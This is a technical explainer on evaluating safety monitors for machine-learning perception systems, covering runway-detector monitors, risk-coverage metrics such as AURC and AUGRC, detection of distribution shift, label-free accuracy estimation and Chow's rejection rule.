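Filters can do much better on familiar data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a classifier of small photographs that was wrong on 7.1 per cent of the test images. A filter based on the entropy of the classifier's class probabilities, which is low when one class dominates, accepted 85 per cent of the images with an error rate of 2.05 per cent, which means it rejected about 75 per cent of the wrong answers and 11 per cent of the right ones.

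### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Researchers have judged safety monitors by different measures in different applications. Guerin and colleagues proposed three quantities to unify these measures. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it. Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with a perfect model. Availability cost is how much of its mission the system gives up because of the monitor.

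When each input stands alone, as in the runway tests, these become shares of all inputs:

safety gain (SG) = share of inputs answered wrongly and refused

residual hazard (RH) = share answered wrongly and accepted

availability cost (AC) = share answered rightly and refused

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to e, the error rate without a filter. Coverage is 1 − SG − AC, and the accepted error rate follows:

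R = RH / (1 − SG − AC)

A trivial filter can achieve the best possible value of each quantity. Rejecting every input gives the highest possible safety gain and no residual hazard, while accepting every input gives no availability cost.

Counting errors on single inputs also doesn't show what happens afterwards. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and ran the scenario 53 times with smoke, glare and other disturbances. When they scored the monitor by whether it caught the pedestrian detector's errors, it did well, with a safety gain of 18.7 per cent, a residual hazard of 6.0 per cent and an availability cost of 6.5 per cent. They then scored it by what happened to the car. Accidents occurred in 15 per cent of the scenarios without the monitor, and the monitor prevented half of them, but it cut the car's availability by 80 per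 cent because any alarm, even a false one, stopped the car for the rest of the run.

Rejecting a good answer can be dangerous, and the amount of harm depends on the fallback. In tests of a drone that has to pick an emergency landing site, the monitor sometimes reduced safety because it rejected a safe site and left a worse option. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, therefore recommends evaluating a monitor inside the system it serves, for example by running the same scenarios with and without it.

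### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

The runway study is a good worked example because Dario and colleagues report all three quantities for each monitor and each combination. They run three monitors in sequence. The first, a position check, compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the written limits of the design domain, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10 degrees. The second is the distribution check on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. If an image passes both, the runway detector runs, and the third monitor, an output check, examines the raw scores behind each box the detector draws. The team fitted the output check by recording the ranges of those scores for correct detections on training images. A detection with scores outside these ranges leads to a refusal.

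The table covers the same 2,212 test images as before. Its first and last columns of figures are calculated from the published shares.

| Monitor | Refused | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position check | 20.5% | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Distribution check | 19.1% | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
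| Output check | 10.6% | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and output checks | 27.7% | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent. The accepted error rate fell much less, to 17.7 per cent. Most of the drop in residual hazard came from answering fewer images. The monitors refused 40.8 per cent of them, and refusing that many at random would have lowered the residual hazard to 12.0 per cent.

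The distribution check's small edge over random refusal could be due to chance. The check refused about 422 images, and the detector had been wrong on about 91 of them. Refusing the same number at random would have caught about 85 errors, give or take 7. The real margin of error is wider because the images are grouped by runway. The output check refused only about 234 images and caught roughly 88 errors, compared with 47 for random refusal.

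Adding the distribution check to the other two did not change the accepted error rate either. It refused a further 13 per cent of images, and the detector was wrong on about 18 per cent of those, the same rate as among the images the other two had accepted. Dario and colleagues consider the three checks complementary because their combined safety gain nearly equals the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, because three independent filters that refused images at random, at the same three rates, would together have had a safety gain of 8.6 per cent, compared with the 9.7 per cent observed.

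These results concern one small detector and a deliberately simple distribution check. The base error rate is also slightly uncertain. The paper gives the detector's recall, the share of runways it found, as 78.1 per cent. With one runway in every image, that implies errors on at least 21.9 per cent of images, not 20.2, a difference larger than the effect of the distribution check.

The team also damaged the test images in five ways at three strengths. The next table shows some of the results, with accepted error rates again calculated from the published shares.

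| Damage to the images | Error rate, no monitor | Refused by distribution check | Accepted error rate, distribution check | Accepted error rate, output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light brightening | 28.1% | 81.0% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Light defocus blur | 24.6% | 34.0% | 26.2% | 22.2% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| Heavy frosted-glass blur | 40.7% | 71.7% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| Medium noise | 60.0% | 100% | no answers | 68.9% |
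| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | no answers | 88.6% |

In medium fog, the distribution check rejected 76 per cent of the images the detector got wrong and 79 per cent of those it got right, so the error rate among accepted images rose. The same happened with several kinds of blur. The check was responding to the fog, but the images that looked foggiest were not the ones the detector got wrong.

The output check did better in fog and blur but failed with noise. Under heavy noise, it refused 46 per cent of the detector's few right answers and only 6 per cent of its wrong ones. Dario and colleagues explain that whatever disturbs a model can also disturb a monitor that reads its internal values, and they recommend filtering out plainly abnormal images first. The noise results support this recommendation, since the distribution check refused every heavily noisy image.

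### Risk-coverage curves

These figures all describe fixed thresholds. To compare scores before choosing a threshold, researchers draw a risk-coverage curve. They sort the test inputs from most to least trusted, accept only the first, then the first two, and so on, and plot the error rate among accepted inputs against coverage, the fraction accepted. With a useful score, the error rate is low at low coverage and rises to the model's overall error rate at full coverage. Rejecting inputs at random gives a flat curve on average.

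The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reduces the curve to one number, and lower is better. If Rᵢ is the error rate among the i most trusted of N inputs:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the risk-coverage curve as the expected error rate on accepted inputs when coverage is picked at random. Nobody picks coverage that way in practice, and the average gives great weight to confident mistakes. If the most confident answer is wrong, it raises the error rate at every coverage level, and raises it most at low coverage, where few other answers are accepted. By the weights in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a mistake ranked first among ten inputs counts 29 times as much as one ranked last.

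In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues proposed AURC as the main measure for all research on failure detection, because it reflects both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. An overlapping team reversed that advice in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), showing that AURC can give a better score to a system with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. In their example from a standard collection of small photographs, one system made 446 mistakes, but only four confident ones produced the peaks that worsened its curve. The images behind such confident mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled.

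The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is a proposed replacement for AURC. It averages the residual hazard, which is the share of all inputs that are both wrong and accepted, over all coverages. A mistake's weight falls steadily with its rank, so with ten inputs, a mistake ranked first weighs ten times as much as one ranked last. Ranking 13 scores by AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

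On a large test set, AUGRC depends only on the model's accuracy and on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is the accuracy, and AUROC_f is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a model as accurate as the runway detector, AUGRC would be 0.101 with random scores and 0.020 with a perfect ranking.

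A small example shows how the two areas can disagree. Two scores rank the same ten answers, two of which are wrong.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong answers | 1st and 10th | 4th and 5th |
| Error rate with 3 accepted | 33% | 0% |
| Error rate with 9 accepted | 11% | 22% |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.194 |
| AUGRC | 0.110 | 0.130 |

AURC favours B and AUGRC favours A. Regardless of these areas, an engineer who needs to accept only three answers in ten should choose B, and one who needs to accept nine in ten should choose A.

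The same thing happens with real models. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that a filter with a good area outperformed its rival at coverages of 50 to 70 per cent but did worse at 80 per cent. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) found a similar conflict between AUGRC and a fixed operating point when matching medical terms to database entries, though the gap at that point was within the noise. It also notes that, for a single fixed model, AUGRC ranks scores in the same order as AUROC_f, so reporting both adds no independent evidence.

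Neither area accounts for how serious the mistakes are. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical error rates at every coverage even though one makes far more harmful mistakes. For example, a detector that misses the runway and one that draws its box slightly too wide may have the same curve. Researchers can give serious mistakes a higher loss in the AUGRC calculation, but someone must first decide how serious each kind of mistake is.

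### Why a detector's AUROC is no substitute

Papers on OOD detection report a different AUROC from the one in the formula. Theirs measures how well a detector separates out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this AUROC is computed from samples of both kinds of input without using the model's answers, so it cannot show whether the filter rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

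A score can be good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs but poor at detecting misclassified ones, or the reverse. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples had an average AUROC of 0.88 for detecting out-of-distribution images, but only 0.63 for distinguishing a network's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. Maximum softmax probability scored 0.85 on the second task.

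*MOOD*, the benchmark on materials, found the opposite. None of its 15 detectors recognised new materials much better than chance (mean AUROC was at most 0.531). Yet refusing the inputs they scored as most unusual removed large prediction errors somewhat more often than random refusal did. Depending on the detector, this filtering closed between 14 and 37 per cent of the gap between random refusal and an ideal filter that refuses the worst predictions first.

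The error rate of accepted inputs depends on how common novel inputs are, but AUROC does not. Suppose a check accepts 95 per cent of known inputs and 40 per cent of novel ones, and the model is wrong on 5 per cent of the accepted known inputs and all of the accepted novel ones. If 1 per cent of inputs are novel, 5.4 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. If half are novel, 33 per cent are wrong, although the AUROC is the same.

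### Common mistakes

Test sets often contain far too many foreign inputs. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that researchers usually mix known and foreign inputs in equal numbers, and *MOOD* still does so. Equal numbers are convenient for comparing detectors, but they make a filter look like a better safeguard than it is. If half the runway images came from a camera with heavy noise, the distribution check would lower the error rate from 50.9 to 19.9 per cent. If only 1 per cent did, the check would lower it from 20.8 to 19.9 per cent.

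Another mistake is to choose the threshold using the test data. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that many benchmarks in effect set a new threshold for each out-of-distribution dataset, which a deployed system cannot do. One detector they tested had to reject 4.7 per cent of known images to reach its best balance on downsized ImageNet photographs, and 18.5 per cent to reach it on images of house numbers. With a single threshold that rejected 5 per cent of known images, it accepted 4 per cent of the photographs and 51 per cent of the house numbers.

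The remedy is to use separate data for each step. Gogulapati used 45,000 images to train the classifier, 2,000 to choose the best training checkpoint, two sets of 1,000 to fit the scores, another 1,000 to set the thresholds and 10,000 for a single final test. Even then, the measured error rate is an estimate from a finite sample, and a guarantee about future inputs needs a confidence bound. Filters with two scores and two thresholds need the same separation. Li, Sha and colleagues have adapted AURC for these filters. Their version uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so they describe it as an optimistic bound.

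Residual hazard is the number of wrong boxes that reach the rest of the aircraft per hundred images, including images the system rejects, but people also read it as the error rate of the system's answers. In medium fog, the runway system's residual hazard fell from 26.1 to 6.2 per cent with the distribution check. The system answered about a fifth of the images and got 29 per cent of those wrong. A pilot who wants to know how far to trust the box on the screen needs that 29 per cent figure, the accepted error rate.

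Under heavy noise, the system gave no answers, so the residual hazard was zero. In such cases the accepted error rate is zero divided by zero, and Gogulapati reports it as undefined rather than zero.

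## Shift that stays within the accepted range

An error rate for accepted inputs, measured on a test set, applies to that test set's mix of inputs. After deployment the mix can change, and so can the right answers. Either change can raise the error rate while the filter keeps accepting the same share of inputs.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a model handles two groups of inputs, and the filter accepts all of both. The model gets 2 per cent of the first group wrong and 20 per cent of the second. If wₖ is group k's share of accepted inputs and eₖ is the error rate within that group:

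accepted error rate R = Σ wₖ · eₖ

In training, the easy group supplies 90 per cent of inputs, so the error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per cent. In use, the easy group supplies only 60 per cent, and the error rate rises to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 per cent. No single input is unusual, because the training data contained both groups. Coverage stays the same, so counting refusals doesn't reveal the increase in errors.

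By the same formula, if the error rate within each group stays fixed, no change in the mix of groups can raise the overall rate above that of the worst group, here 20 per cent. An engineer who knows the groups can work out this worst case before deployment. In medicine, however, the attributes that define the groups often go unrecorded or unrecognised, as Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

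An experiment with handwritten digits tested whether a distribution check could detect this kind of shift. The check was ODIN, a refinement of maximum softmax probability (MSP) that rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before taking the top probability. It was set to accept 95 per cent of known images. When the training data contained no fives, ODIN refused 80 per cent of fives. When the training data contained all ten digits and the new inputs were all fives, it refused 4 per cent, close to the 5 per cent of familiar images it was set to refuse. The digit classifiers were 98 per cent accurate, so this shift may have done little harm, but ODIN would probably have missed a harmful one too.

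Shifts within the accepted range can be harmful in medical imaging. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, trained a tumour detector on tissue images from five hospitals and tested it on images from the same five. It was wrong on 14.0 per cent of test images overall, but the error rate ranged from 7.4 per cent at the best hospital to 24.1 per cent at the worst. If the worst hospital's share of the test images rose from 31 to 60 per cent, the overall error rate would rise to about 18 per cent.

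The gaps were smaller for the same team's model for grading diabetic eye disease. It was right on 86.8 per cent of images overall and on between 81 and 90 per cent in every ethnic group large enough to measure, so a change in the mix of these groups could raise its error rate by about 6 percentage points at most.

### When the right answer changes

Concept shift, such as a lower cut-off for diagnosing hypertension, can raise the error rate without any change in the inputs. Suppose doctors lower the cut-off from 140 to 130, and 15 per cent of readings lie between the two values. A model that classified those readings correctly under the old cut-off now gets them all wrong, so its error rate rises by 15 percentage points while the filter accepts the same patients as before.

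More elaborate checks fail too, because a model computes its answers, confidence and internal features from the input, and none of them changes when only P(y|x) does. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) therefore restrict their method in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* to covariate shift. The same problem arises in learning theory, where some bounds on a model's error in a new setting include a term λ for how well one classifier could fit both the old and the new labels. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that λ cannot generally be estimated without labels from the new setting.

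Real shifts often combine more than one kind of change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a flu season, when more people have the disease and its symptoms may also change because of mutations or partly effective vaccines. A monitor of inputs may detect that more patients are coughing, but it cannot measure how much the link between coughing and the disease has changed. Measuring that requires new labels, which can arrive late. If a model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, nobody can fully score its predictions for two weeks.

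### Testing a batch of inputs

A change in the mix of accepted inputs may be detectable in a batch even though it can't be detected from a single input. A two-sample test compares a batch of inputs from use with a reference batch from validation, and estimates how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if both came from the same distribution. The reference batch should first pass through the same filter, because otherwise the test may detect a difference caused by the filter removing inputs from the other batch.

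In the 2023 study, Koch and colleagues compared three such tests. The best one trains a classifier to tell validation images from deployment images. If both come from the same distribution, the classifier cannot do better than chance on images held back from training. The team measured the difference between the classifier's average outputs on two held-back batches, then shuffled images between the batches many times to see how large a difference could arise by chance. They set the test's false alarm rate at 5 per cent.

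The next table shows results for the eye-disease model. In each row, the deployment images come entirely from one group of patients or images.

| Deployment images | Model's accuracy | Batches of 10 flagged | Batches of 50 flagged | Batches of 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accepted image quality | 84.5% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| Patients with other conditions | 84.3% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
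| Women | 87.9% | 7% | 58% | 78% |

Accuracy on all images together was 86.8 per cent, so the model was slightly more accurate on women than on the full mix. Even so, the test flagged most batches of 100. It detects a change in the images, but someone still has to find out whether the change matters. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also criticizes tests that compare one input feature at a time, because they can raise alarms when performance hasn't fallen.

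The test also needs more data than the batches contain, because its classifier must first train on images from deployment. When the team cut the training set from 78,126 images to 1 per cent of that number, the share of lower-quality 100-image batches that the test flagged fell from 100 to 72 per cent. Shifts in deployment are usually partial. The test remained reliable when the team made lower-quality images five times as likely to appear, but detecting a milder change would take larger batches.

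Batch tests can also miss a shift that lowers accuracy. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 images, which the team attributed to slightly harder pictures. Ginsberg and colleagues later ran five distribution tests on batches of 50 of the new CIFAR-10 images, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent. Four of the tests flagged 4 or 5 per cent of batches, about the rate expected without any shift, and the fifth flagged 12 per cent.

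Detectors may miss even visible changes for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) examined 40 detectors that score single images and found that their performance varied with the colour of an artefact in the image. Performance dropped more for detectors that use a network's features than for those that use its confidence.

### Alarms for harmful shift

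Podkopaev and Ramdas propose testing the error rate itself, using labels that arrive after the model has answered. If R_S is the error rate on data like the training data, R_T is the error rate in use and ε is the increase that the user will tolerate, the alarm should sound only when:

R_T > R_S + ε

Because neither rate is known exactly, the method computes an upper confidence bound on R_S from a fixed set of labelled examples and a lower confidence bound on R_T that it updates as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε. The method makes no assumptions about the kind of shift, so it also covers concept shift.

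Engineers would like to check for an alarm after every new label, but an ordinary statistical test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if it is run once. A weekly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the user sets.

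The tolerance must be chosen carefully, because one that is too wide can hide a large rise in the error rate. In the two-group example, suppose the engineer measures the original 3.8 per cent error rate on 1,000 labelled inputs. The 95 per cent upper bound is then about 5 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 points, an alarm would require the lower bound on the error rate in use to exceed 10 per cent. The true rate in use is 9.2 per cent, so the alarm would almost certainly never sound, although the rate has more than doubled. With a tolerance of 2 points, a single test would need roughly 500 labels for an even chance of an alarm, and continuous monitoring would need more.

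In Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments, the alarms did not match what a person would expect from the images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then fed it digits that were blurred, scribbled over or moved within the frame, in batches of 50 and with a tolerance of 10 points. Only moving the digit consistently did enough harm to cross the threshold, though a person would arguably consider it the mildest change. They also monitored a predictor that returns a set of candidate labels for each photograph, and only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the right label too often.

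When conditions drift, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent increase. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related procedure takes longer, on average, to detect smaller increases in error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still controls false alarms and aims to shorten the delay. All these methods depend on which answers people label. If reviewers only check answers that already look doubtful, the measured error rate won't be the rate among all accepted answers.

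### Disagreement in place of labels

Detectron, a test by Ginsberg and colleagues, needs no new labels. It trains new classifiers of the same type as the deployed model to fit the original training data and to disagree with the deployed model on a new batch. Fitting the training data takes priority. For a batch of m inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on the entire batch counts for less than classifying one more training example correctly. If the new classifiers can still disagree with the deployed model on many inputs, the training data did not determine the labels of those inputs, and the deployed model's predictions for them may be guesses.

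Some disagreement is always possible, so the team repeated the procedure on 100 familiar batches and set the alarm at the 95th percentile of the results. Two versions of Detectron flagged 83 and 92 per cent of the batches of 50 new CIFAR-10 images. The distribution tests had missed most of these batches. With only ten images per batch, Detectron flagged 97 per cent of batches of tissue images from other hospitals, but little more than a third of batches of new CIFAR-10 images.

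The 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies only when the data hasn't shifted. Detectron could raise alarms more often under a harmless shift, because the team didn't calibrate it for that case. It also requires the training data and further training at deployment, which may be awkward for a hospital. And it would miss a group of inputs on which every classifier that fits the training data makes the same mistake.

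*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for training data with a monitor called D3M. D3M learns a distribution over the weights of the network's final layer instead of one fixed set. At deployment it samples many versions of that layer, finds the one whose answers differ most from the model's, and compares that disagreement with the usual level on familiar batches.

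The team tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days from hospital records. They trained one version on pre-2018 records and ran it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. They trained another version on patients aged 18 to 52, and its performance dropped clearly as the share of patients from other age groups grew. D3M and every other method they tried flagged that shift. It was an easier case than a change in the proportions of groups already in the training data, because the training data contained nobody older than 52.

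D3M's results on small batches are noisy. With 50 patients from a heart-disease dataset, it detected the shift 69 per cent of the time on average, but the standard deviation over ten training runs was 33 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M resists false alarms when a shift is harmless, but the proof relies on assumptions about the shift and the true labels that a user without labels can't check.

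### Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm doesn't measure how high the error rate has become. Several methods try to estimate it from unlabelled inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these methods commonly assume P(y|x) is unchanged, which excludes concept shift.

Importance weighting reuses old labelled examples but weights each one by its group's new share divided by its old share. In the two-group example, the easy group's share falls from 90 to 60 per cent, so each easy example gets a weight of 60/90, or 0.67, and each hard example gets a weight of 40/10, or 4. The weighted error rate is 0.9 × 0.67 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 × 20, which gives the correct 9.2 per cent.

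The estimate is less precise than one would expect from 1,000 old labeled examples, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, because only about 100 of them come from the hard group and each of that group's roughly 20 errors counts four times. If the groups are unknown, the engineer has to estimate the weights from the inputs, which is difficult for images. The method also fails if some new inputs have no counterpart among the old ones, because weighting cannot replace missing examples. For cases where the assumptions hold, *ShiftBench* compares nine methods that either certify a model's performance for each group or abstain.

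An easier method is to average the model's confidence. The engineer adjusts the confidence on labelled validation data until its average equals the accuracy, then uses the average confidence on new inputs as the estimated accuracy. Suppose the adjusted confidence averages 98 per cent in the easy group and 80 per cent in the hard one. After the mix changes, the overall average is 90.8 per cent, which is the true accuracy. But the adjustment only ensures that the overall average is 96.2 per cent before the change. If confidence averages 96.2 per cent in both groups, the overall average will stay the same after the change, and the estimate will not reflect any of the increase in errors.

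A similar failure is known to occur when some classes are rare. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain that networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, therefore adjusts each class separately and combines several confidence scores. Over 6,572 test settings, it reduced estimation error in real-world classification tasks by 43 per cent compared with earlier methods. It cannot correct for groups that span classes, such as hospitals, unless someone has identified them.

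Another difficulty is that the evidence comes from the model being assessed. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that this evidence becomes less reliable as shift biases the model's predictions, and proposes using guidance from a separate, more general model. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) takes another approach, training an estimator on past cases in which both the shift and the resulting accuracy are known. This requires labelled datasets from elsewhere, and the estimator's past accuracy may not carry over to a new kind of shift.

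Published estimation errors can be large compared with the changes in error rate that matter. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), the better of two estimators was usually within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. This is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance, but an estimate that is 10 points off could not be used to distinguish an error rate of 3.8 per cent from one of 9.2 per cent.

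### A filter that held up under corruption

Some filters keep accuracy fairly high on the inputs they accept, even as the shift becomes more severe. Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, tested one on CIFAR-10 photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, the system was right on 69.70 per cent of all images but on 93.64 per cent of those it accepted, which they call the "core".

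The filter runs 16 networks on each image and measures how much they disagree. Eight had ordinary training, and eight were specialists trained on images with small adversarial changes. If pₖ is the set of class probabilities from network k, p̄ is the average over all K networks, and H is entropy, the disagreement is:

J(x) = H(p̄(x)) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ(x))

J is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, and it rises as those probabilities diverge. The system accepts an image if J is below a threshold. Jung and Lau chose the threshold on labelled images, some clean and some adversarially altered, so that about 95 per cent of accepted answers would be right. They didn't use any of the 15 corruptions to train the networks or set the threshold.

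A density check, by contrast, uses neither the networks' answers nor any record of their mistakes. Jung and Lau's filter can accept a foggy picture of a car if the networks agree that it is a car, and reject a clear picture if they disagree. At the mildest level of corruption, J was a poor detector of corruption, since it was higher for a corrupted image than for a clean one only 59 per cent of the time, but 98.97 per cent of accepted answers were right.

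The last two columns of the table below are approximate calculations from the published averages.

| Severity | Error rate, all images | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Wrong answers refused | Right answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 64.9% | 1.0% | 93% | 29% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 50.1% | 2.3% | 93% | 42% |
| 5 | 30.3% | 32.1% | 6.4% | 93% | 57% |

The filter refused about 93 per cent of wrong answers at every level, which is strong evidence that a check on the answer can keep working under shifts it was not tuned for. The error rate among accepted answers still rose sixfold, because there were three times as many wrong answers, so three times as many got through, and the number of accepted right answers fell by half. At the worst level, the rate exceeded the 5 per cent that Jung and Lau had aimed for on their validation data. An operator could at least have told from the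 falling coverage that conditions had changed.

Readers can't tell from totals like these what happened to individual images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, recommend keeping each clean image paired with its altered version. Evaluators can then distinguish images that the model still gets right but now rejects from images that it still accepts but now gets wrong. The two cases need different remedies, since the first reduces coverage and the second is a safety problem.

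Agreement between networks also gives no protection when they make the same mistake. The same filter accepted 14 per cent of photographs from CIFAR-100 and 10 per cent of house numbers. The networks had never learned the classes in either set, so all of those answers were wrong. In a separate test with a looser threshold, Jung and Lau used stronger adversarial changes designed to fool the eight ordinary networks. The full set of 16 networks accepted 22 per cent of the altered images and got half of those wrong.

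## Adding a second check on whether the answer is correct

A distribution check accepts most familiar inputs, including those the model gets wrong. Selective prediction targets these in-distribution errors by having the model answer only when its chance of error appears low enough, and abstain otherwise. To decide, the system needs a correctness score, which ranks inputs by how likely the model's answer is to be right.

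### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a refusal costs c, which stands for a pilot's attention or a doctor's time. Let r(x) be the chance that the model's answer to input x is wrong. Answering then costs r(x) on average and refusing costs c, so the system should answer when:

r(x) < c

Under Chow's rule, if an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, the model should answer whenever its chance of error is below 10 per cent. If 100 inputs each have a 4 per cent chance of error, answering them all produces 4 errors on average, while refusing them all is as bad as 10 errors. At a 15 per cent chance of error, answering produces 15 errors on average, so refusing is better.

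Many engineers can't assign a penalty to a refusal, so they aim for a fixed error rate or coverage instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that both goals lead to the same rule with a different threshold. The system accepts the inputs with the lowest r(x) first and stops when accepting more would exceed the target. This holds for any fixed classifier, even a poor one. A correctness score can replace r(x) if it ranks the inputs in the same order.

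A limit on the error rate across all accepted inputs still allows some individual inputs to have a higher chance of error. If half the inputs have a 2 per cent chance of error and the other half have an 8 per cent chance, the average is 5 per cent, so a system with a 5 per cent limit can accept them all.

In practice nobody knows r(x), the true chance of error on an input. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best possible error detector rejects inputs when r(x) exceeds a threshold, but that training examples are generally not enough to learn r(x). Systems therefore estimate it from the model's own probabilities, usually as 1 − MSP. *DOCTOR* proposes 1 − Σ pₖ² as an alternative, where pₖ is the probability of class k. If the top class has probability 0.6, this score is 0.48 when one rival has the remaining 0.4 and 0.60 when four rivals have 0.1 each, while 1 −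 MSP is 0.4 in both cases. Granese and colleagues reported better results than MSP on images and text, but in later tests by Shin and Kim the score ranked errors slightly worse than MSP on each of three ImageNet networks.

### When novel inputs also occur

Chow's rule assumes that every input comes from the training distribution. Now suppose that a share π of inputs comes from a different distribution, and that the model is always wrong on those. Let p(x) be the density of known inputs at x and q(x) the density of novel ones. Answering a novel input costs d, refusing it costs c′, and refusing a known input still costs c. The average costs at x are proportional to:

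answer: (1 − π) · p(x) · r(x) + π · q(x) · d

refuse: (1 − π) · p(x) · c + π · q(x) · c′

The system should answer when the first is smaller. Dividing both by (1 − π) · p(x) and rearranging gives:

r(x) + (d − c′) · π/(1 − π) · q(x)/p(x) < c

The left side adds the chance of error to a weighted ratio of the two densities. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* derives the rule in this form. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) reaches an equivalent rule and describes it as a confidence threshold that varies with the input. The more novel an input looks, the more confident the model must be before the system uses its answer. If there are no novel inputs, π is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If only novelty matters, the system should compare the density ratio alone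 with a threshold. The full rule therefore covers both kinds of refusal that Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish, for ambiguity and for novelty.

If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every refusal has a loss of c, the weight is (1 − c) · π/(1 − π). Under the rule, the system should then answer whenever the overall chance of a wrong answer, including the chance that the input is novel, is below c.

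Suppose a fifth of the inputs to a cat-versus-dog classifier are novel, and a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error. The weight is then 0.8 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.2, so the system should answer when r + 0.2 · q/p is below 0.2. The figures for these three photographs are invented.

| Photograph | Chance of error if known, r | Density ratio, q/p | r + 0.2 · q/p | Overall chance of a wrong answer | Best decision |
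|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fox that looks like a dog | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.42 | 35% | Refuse |
| A cat in an odd pose | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 14% | Answer |
| A cat and a dog together | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 41% | Refuse |

The fox ranks as the safest of the three on the correctness score alone, so any threshold that accepts the cat also accepts the fox. The photograph with two animals ranks as the safest on the density ratio alone, so any threshold that accepts the cat also accepts that photograph. No threshold on either score alone gives the correct decision for all three.

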